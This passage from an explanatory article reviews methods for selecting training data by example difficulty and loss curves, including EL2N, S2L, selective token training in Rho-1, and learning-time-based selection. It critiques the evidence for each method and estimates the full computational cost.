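| Easiest half | 1.27 | 38° | 21% |
| Random half | 0.80 | 51° | 29% |
| Hardest half | 0.32 | 72° | 40% |

Hard examples lie so close to the boundary that each provides little information about its overall direction.

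With plenty of data, the learner soon has a roughly correct boundary and only small errors remain. If its boundary is 5° off, an example with a margin of 0.05 has a 28% chance of being on the wrong side, but an example with a margin of 1 has practically no chance. Only hard examples, those with small margins, can reveal the remaining error, so they become the ones worth keeping.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a ResNet18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N. They suggest that Toneva's and Paul's teams missed it because both started with large datasets. The reversal also means that an example's usefulness depends on the size of the dataset, so a photograph worth keeping in a large dataset can be worth removing from a small one.

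The theory also predicts that if the share of data kept is fixed, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples kept, as it does with random selection. The error can fall exponentially or faster if the share kept shrinks as the dataset grows, but only if the scores are accurate. If the margins come from a preliminary perceptron whose direction is 10° off, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20° off, the limit is 46%. Sorscher and colleagues saw signs of such a limit on SVHN when the EL2N scores came from a network trained for 4 epochs, but not when it had trained for 40. Scores from very early in training may therefore be accurate enough only for light pruning.

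### Few scores work well on ImageNet

Most pruning experiments had used small datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores on ImageNet, including forgetting counts, two versions of EL2N and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. They trained networks on the images each score ranked hardest and measured how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses. Most scores beat random selection, but only a few matched full-data accuracy with a clearly smaller training set, and these still needed about 80% of the images. Memorisation scores did particularly well, but Feldman and Zhang had to train 2,000 networks to compute them.

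The results may be modest partly because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative images. Pruning by any of the scores also removed more images from some classes than from others, which lowered accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance the classes in all their ImageNet experiments.

They also tested a score that uses neither labels nor learning curves. They took image representations from a network trained without labels, grouped them with k-means, and scored each image by its distance from the nearest group centre. Keeping the images with the largest distances worked at least as well as keeping those with high memorisation scores, until only 70% to 80% of the dataset was left. Learning curves therefore aren't necessary for finding images to remove, at least at this level of pruning.

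### Choosing fine-tuning data with a small model

Rules for choosing training data in image classification don't always carry over to pretrained language models. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) applied EL2N and GraNd to the fine-tuning of language models and found that neither gave acceptable results early in fine-tuning. On some datasets, removing the *highest*-scoring examples gave better accuracy than using the whole dataset, perhaps because those examples were noisy.

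Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, avoid choosing between easy and hard examples. Their method selects examples with many different loss curves:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the data and record the loss on every example at regular intervals.
2. Cluster the examples by their loss curves, treating each source of data separately.
3. Go through the clusters from smallest to largest, sharing the remaining budget equally among the remaining clusters. If a cluster is smaller than its share, take all of it. Otherwise, choose examples from it at random.

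With a budget of 300 examples and clusters of 20, 200 and 1,000, the method takes 20, 140 and 140 examples from the clusters, respectively. Examples with rare curves are therefore much more likely to be selected than in a random sample.

The small model was Pythia-70M, and the data were the 262,040 mathematics problems in MathInstruct. Pythia-410M did better when trained on 30,000 problems chosen by S2L (11% of the data) than on the full dataset. With that many problems, none of the competing methods beat random selection. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from a different family.

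| Data used to fine-tune Phi-2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 50,000 with the largest fall in loss | 48.7% |
| 50,000 with middling perplexity | 52.5% |
| 50,000 at random | 54.1% |
| 50,000 with the least confident predictions | 54.3% |
| 50,000 most representative by hidden states | 54.5% |
| 50,000 chosen by S2L | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 | 57.7% |

Selecting the problems whose loss fell the most did worse than random selection, so an example is not necessarily useful just because the model learns a lot on it.

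S2L recovers most of what random selection loses, but these runs saved no training time. Yang and colleagues trained on every subset for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset would take, so a model trained on 50,000 problems saw each one about 16 times.

Other S2L experiments shortened training by using half the data for the usual number of epochs. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 65.4% with half the data and 65.2% with all of it. Llama-2-7B's average fell from 50.4% with all the data to 48.2% with half, mainly because of a large drop on one of the six tests. These experiments didn't include a randomly chosen half for comparison, so they don't show how much the selection helped. An experiment on summarizing radiology reports did compare S2L with random selection. With about half of 61,500 reports, S2L matched or beat full-data training on three measures of quality,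 while random selection did worse than full-data training on all three.

### Training on selected tokens

Lin and colleagues select single tokens instead of whole examples. Their method, Selective Language Modeling (SLM), which produced the Rho-1 models, doesn't use their four classes of loss curve or even a whole curve. It compares the current loss of the model in training, $\ell_\theta$, with the loss of a reference model that has trained on carefully chosen text:

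$$\ell_\Delta(x_i) = \ell_\theta(x_i) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$$

In each batch, only the tokens with the highest excess loss $\ell_\Delta$ count toward the update. The other tokens stay in the text as context.

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unpredictable | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

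In this invented example, selecting by loss alone would favour the unpredictable token, while excess loss favours the learnable one.

Lin and colleagues continued training two existing models on about 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and compared their method with ordinary training on the same pages. TinyLlama, trained on the top 60% of tokens, averaged 38.1% on nine tests, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training. Mistral-7B, trained on the top 70%, averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

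Much of this gain probably comes from the reference model's data. That model was trained on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. The baseline wasn't trained on this text. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on the ordinary web pages alone, and selected tokens by its loss and uncertainty. The best version raised TinyLlama's average on six tests by 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 for the method with the high-quality reference. The two versions score tokens differently, so the gap isn't entirely due to the data. A model trained directly on both the web pages and the high-quality text would be a fairer baseline.

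### Favouring what the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues used the learning times from their sigmoid fits to choose data for one stage of training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens. They then scored each text sample by the share of its tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Finally, they returned to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the high-scoring samples and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

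Their second policy changes the mix throughout training. It fits a power law to each sample's loss curve, predicts how much the loss will fall next, and favours the samples with the largest predicted fall. They started it after 1,000 steps of a new run on 5 billion tokens, and from then on the model reached the same losses about 1.12 times as fast as the baseline.

Both comparisons use only the original mix as a baseline. The model learned books and academic papers earlier than code on average, so favouring samples learned in one period also changes the mix of text types. A control that changed the mix in the same way but chose samples at random within each type would show whether the learning times of individual samples matter.

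Experiments on the modular arithmetic problems give better evidence that timing matters. Wang and colleagues divided the problems into 100 bins by learning time and resumed training from three checkpoints. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from problems learned very early to a single bin.

| Training resumed at step | Most useful bins | Speed in reaching a target loss, relative to the original mix |
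|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25–30 | 2.32 times |
| 200,000 | 50–60 | 3.42 times |
| 300,000 | 70–90 | 5.58 times |

The most useful bins had learning times close to the point where training resumed, and bins far from it hardly helped. The best bins changed from stage to stage, so learning times did more than separate good problems from bad ones. The extra training moved the drops in loss to earlier steps without making them sharper, as the theory predicts.

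The order of learning was also fairly stable when the mix of problem lengths changed, with a correlation of 0.87 between the orders under the two mixes. But learning time in this task largely follows problem length, so selecting by length might work just as well. The gains on real text are probably much smaller because each text sample contains tokens with many different learning times, and the method can't select some of them without including the rest.

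### Useful scores and wrong explanations

A selection method can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Selecting ImageNet images by memorisation score worked about as well as selecting them by distance from group centres. Unusual images probably rank high on both measures, so the success of memorisation scores doesn't show that an image is worth keeping *because* the network memorises it.

S2L illustrates the problem more precisely. Yang and colleagues argue that examples with similar loss curves also have similar gradients, so a few can stand in for the rest of their cluster. They prove a limit on how much the gradients can differ, but the limit includes a term for the curvature of the loss that remains even if the curves are identical. Suppose the losses on two examples are

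$$\ell_1=\ln(1+e^{-\theta_1}), \qquad \ell_2=\ln(1+e^{-\theta_2})$$

and both parameters start at zero. Gradient descent on the average loss changes both parameters equally, so the two curves are identical at every step. But the gradients are at right angles, and training on one example does nothing for the other.

S2L may work simply because taking equal numbers from each cluster gives a more varied set of problems. Yang and colleagues found that most clusters consisted mainly of one mathematical topic, although separating the data by source may have contributed to this. They could test this explanation by taking equal numbers of problems from each topic, or by clustering on final loss alone. If either did as well as S2L, the shape of the curves would not be needed to explain S2L's success.

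Wang and colleagues' two policies produce similar gains, although one models token losses as sigmoids and the other models sample losses as power laws. Both descriptions can hold, because many sudden drops within a sample can add up to a smooth curve. The gain from the power-law policy is therefore not evidence that tokens are learned in steps. The arithmetic experiments support the theory better because they test a more specific prediction, about when each group of problems will be useful.

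### Counting the full cost

Papers often report how much less data a method needs without counting the computation used to choose the data. The estimates below include the computation for both choosing the data and training on it, as a share of the computation for ordinary training on all the data. They assume that computation is proportional to model size and to the number of examples processed, and that measuring the loss on an example takes a third as much computation as training on it. The estimates for forgetting counts are based on the training times that Toneva and colleagues report, which are 2 hours for the ResNet18 used to compute the scores and 8 hours for the larger WideResNet trained on data chosen with those scores.

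| Method and final model | Choosing the data | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting counts, WideResNet, 70% of CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| EL2N, 50% of CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| S2L, Pythia-410M, 11% of MathInstruct | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| S2L, Llama-2-7B, 50% of MathInstruct | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SLM, TinyLlama, 60% of tokens | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The S2L figures leave out the separate passes needed to record the losses. Those passes would add little for the 7-billion-parameter model. SLM's final training compute is 1.00 because the model still processes every token, including those that don't count toward the update.

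EL2N starts to save computation only with the third model trained on the same subset. Forgetting counts save a little with the first model, and would save more if the ResNet18's training were stopped early, since Toneva and colleagues found that the ranking was very stable after 75 of the 200 epochs. S2L saves the most when the final model is much bigger than the one that supplies the curves.

SLM uses more computation per run than the baseline but reaches the baseline's accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the training. It needs roughly a third to a quarter of the baseline's computation to reach that accuracy, including the reference model and the scoring. This estimate excludes the work of assembling the high-quality text.

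Wang and colleagues' method takes more computation the more checkpoints they measure. Recording the loss on a billion tokens at 15 checkpoints would take as much computation as training on 5 billion tokens, the full length of their second experiment. They describe the curve fitting as a one-time step whose results many runs can share. A speedup of 1.12 saves about 11% of a run, so if collecting the curves takes as much computation as one run, the method yields a net saving only from the tenth run. That would happen much sooner if curves from a small model could guide the training of a far larger one, as in S2L, but Wang and colleagues tested both policies only on models with 290 million parameters.
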